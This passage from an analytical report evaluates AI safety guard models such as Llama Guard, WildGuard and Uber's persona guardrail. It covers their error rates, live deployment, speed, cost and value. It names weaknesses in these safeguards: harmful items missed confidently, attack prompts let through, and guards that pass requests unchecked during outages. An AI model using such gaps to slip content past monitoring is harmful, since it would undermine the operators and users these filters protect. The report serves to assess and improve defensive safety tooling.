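The gain also depends on whether a model is less confident when it is wrong. Qwen2.5 32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, but OLMo 2 7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Few companies could pay people to review half of their traffic, and reviewing a smaller share reduces errors less. With a fifth of the items set aside, the average error rate on the rest was 21%.

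Hu tested four guards separately, on six of the seven benchmarks. The table's last column shows the error rate on items decided automatically, averaged over all possible shares of items sent to human review. A lower figure means that fewer mistakes would remain after review.

| Model | Harmless items flagged (%) | Harmful items missed (%) | Average error on automated items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
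| WildGuard | 13.1 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8 | 34.5 | 9.4 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8 | 50.2 | 17.4 |
| *Average of the general models* | 32.9 | 18.2 | 14.0 |

Three of the four guards did better than the average general model, so sending their uncertain cases to people should be worthwhile. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each had trained on data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks. However, reviewers who see only uncertain cases can't correct a guard that confidently labels harmful content as safe.

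### Adoption and live results

Companies use released guards. *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built Llama Guard 3 8B into a service that sits between a product and the AI models it uses. Staff at the organisation behind Wikipedia measured the speed of the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard before a planned trial, according to a task on their public project tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. OpenAI uses the same approach as gpt-oss-safeguard in its own products, but with a stronger internal model.

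A company's use of a guard is weak evidence that the guard helps, since the company may have added it because it is cheap or because customers expect one. Showing that a guard helps requires error rates on live traffic, which are hard to find for released guards.

Uber uses a general model as a guard for its AI agents. The guard checks requests to the agents and their final replies (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Guardrail*). It runs Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a written description of each agent's job. Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in live use.

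Uber gives no counts behind these rates, and other figures in the paper raise questions about them. In an offline test, the same model let through 15% of generic attack prompts and 5% of harmless but off-topic ones. The live rate may differ because real attacks are easier to detect or because Uber calculated it differently. The system also rejects prompts that are too long for the guard, which make up 2.1% of traffic. If most of those are harmless and their senders get no answer, Uber turns away more than 1% of legitimate requests.

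The method behind the figures is more useful to other operators than the figures themselves. Pal and colleagues point out that the share of traffic a guard blocks isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show which blocks were correct. Uber therefore has a stronger model label samples of live traffic without access to the guard's decisions. Independent reviewers then check the cases where the two models disagree and some where they agree.

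On Uber's own benchmark, the guard caught 57% of off-topic messages when it had only a general description of the agent's job, and 94% when it had a refined list of permitted tasks. With only a list of forbidden requests, it caught 87% of attacks but 15% of off-topic messages. The benchmark's labels came from the same lists of permitted tasks, which favours a guard that uses them. Still, a narrow product such as a ride-booking assistant may not need a general definition of harm if it can reject everything unrelated to its job.

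Operators can measure a guard's added benefit directly by running it in shadow mode, where it records verdicts but blocks nothing. The main model answers every request, and reviewers can count how many flagged requests led to harmful answers. They would also need to check a sample of unflagged requests to estimate what the guard missed. Uber uses shadow mode to compare new policies with current ones.

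### Speed and cost

Artificial Analysis compares a guard to a tax on every request, because the guard adds time and cost but no feature that users asked for. A product can avoid some of the delay by checking the request while the main model starts working on it.

The delay depends heavily on how the operator runs the guard. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, Llama Guard 3 8B typically adds about half a second per request. Uber's larger model took a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds in a test on a single processor, excluding network delays. It writes one token per decision, and Uber stores the processed form of the instructions, which make up about 93% of the input. Switching to a smaller model didn't solve Uber's speed problem, because the fastest one it tried, Qwen2.5 3B, wrongly blocked between a third and half of legitimate requests.

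Running a small guard is cheap. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* lists a price of $0.484 per million input tokens, so a million checks of 500 tokens each, including the policy, would cost about $240. Guards that reason before they answer cost more. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company sometimes runs its internal reasoning model in the background while the user already has the reply. This avoids delaying the reply, but harmful content may appear before the company can remove it.

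A guard built into the main model could avoid most of this extra computation. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, describes a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations as it works. The classifier added 0.8% to 2.3% to the total processing time of a 122-billion-parameter model. With a smaller main model, it averaged an F1 of 83.6 on text requests, which its developers describe as close to the scores of separate guards. Only operators who run the main model themselves can use this design, because it needs access to those activations.

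Guards can also stop responding, and the product's settings determine what happens to requests when they do. Cloudflare's service lets requests through unchecked if the operator has chosen only to flag harmful content, but blocks them if the operator has set any category to block. An outage can therefore leave the product unprotected or unusable, and benchmark scores don't measure these effects.

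### Is an imperfect filter better than none?

Supporters of released guards argue that small developers would otherwise have no safety tools. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and argues that developers with access to capable models should also have the tools to use them safely. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, the technology chief of ROOST, an open safety-tools organisation, argues that everyone should be free to study, modify and use such technology. Both organisations were promoting a model they had helped to release.

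The medical benchmark supports this argument for products whose main model rarely refuses. Small developers can easily end up with such a model, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 1.6% of the medical queries, but a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical data did so for 61.2%. Even an imperfect filter can then help a great deal. OpenAI's service nearly halved OpenBioLLM's unsafe replies.

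The argument is weaker for a product built on a model that already refuses most harmful requests. Instead of using a released guard, developers can also instruct a general model to screen messages, as Uber does. In GuardBench, an ordinary chat model with a well-written policy outscored Llama Guard 2 on English prompts.

Critics can reply that a weak filter gives false assurance. An operator who sees a guard stop obvious attacks may assume that it also stops subtle ones, and then neglect other precautions. Guards' scores on public benchmarks encourage this mistake because they can overstate performance on new prompts. Qwen3Guard, for example, had much lower recall on Young's new prompts than on public benchmarks. Marketing can make the mistake more likely. Cloudflare promised "risk-free" interactions in the title of its announcement, although Llama Guard 3 8B missed about a third of the harmful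 items in Hu's tests.

There is much less evidence that operators become careless. Uber's account suggests the opposite. The company requires human review of every policy change and acknowledges that its results don't show protection against hidden instructions or unauthorised tool calls. But a company that publishes a detailed account of its safeguards is probably more careful than most.

False assurance from a guard would cancel out the guard's benefit only if it made the operator careless enough to greatly increase the main model's failures. If a guard catches 40% of failures, the product becomes less safe only if the model fails more than $1/(1-0.4) \approx 1.7$ times as often as before. If the guard catches 80%, the model would have to fail more than five times as often.

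Choosing the wrong main model can easily cause an increase of that size, even with a guard in place. On the medical benchmark, OpenBioLLM with OpenAI's moderation service gave unsafe replies to 34% of the queries, while Llama 3.1 8B with no guard did so for 1.6%.
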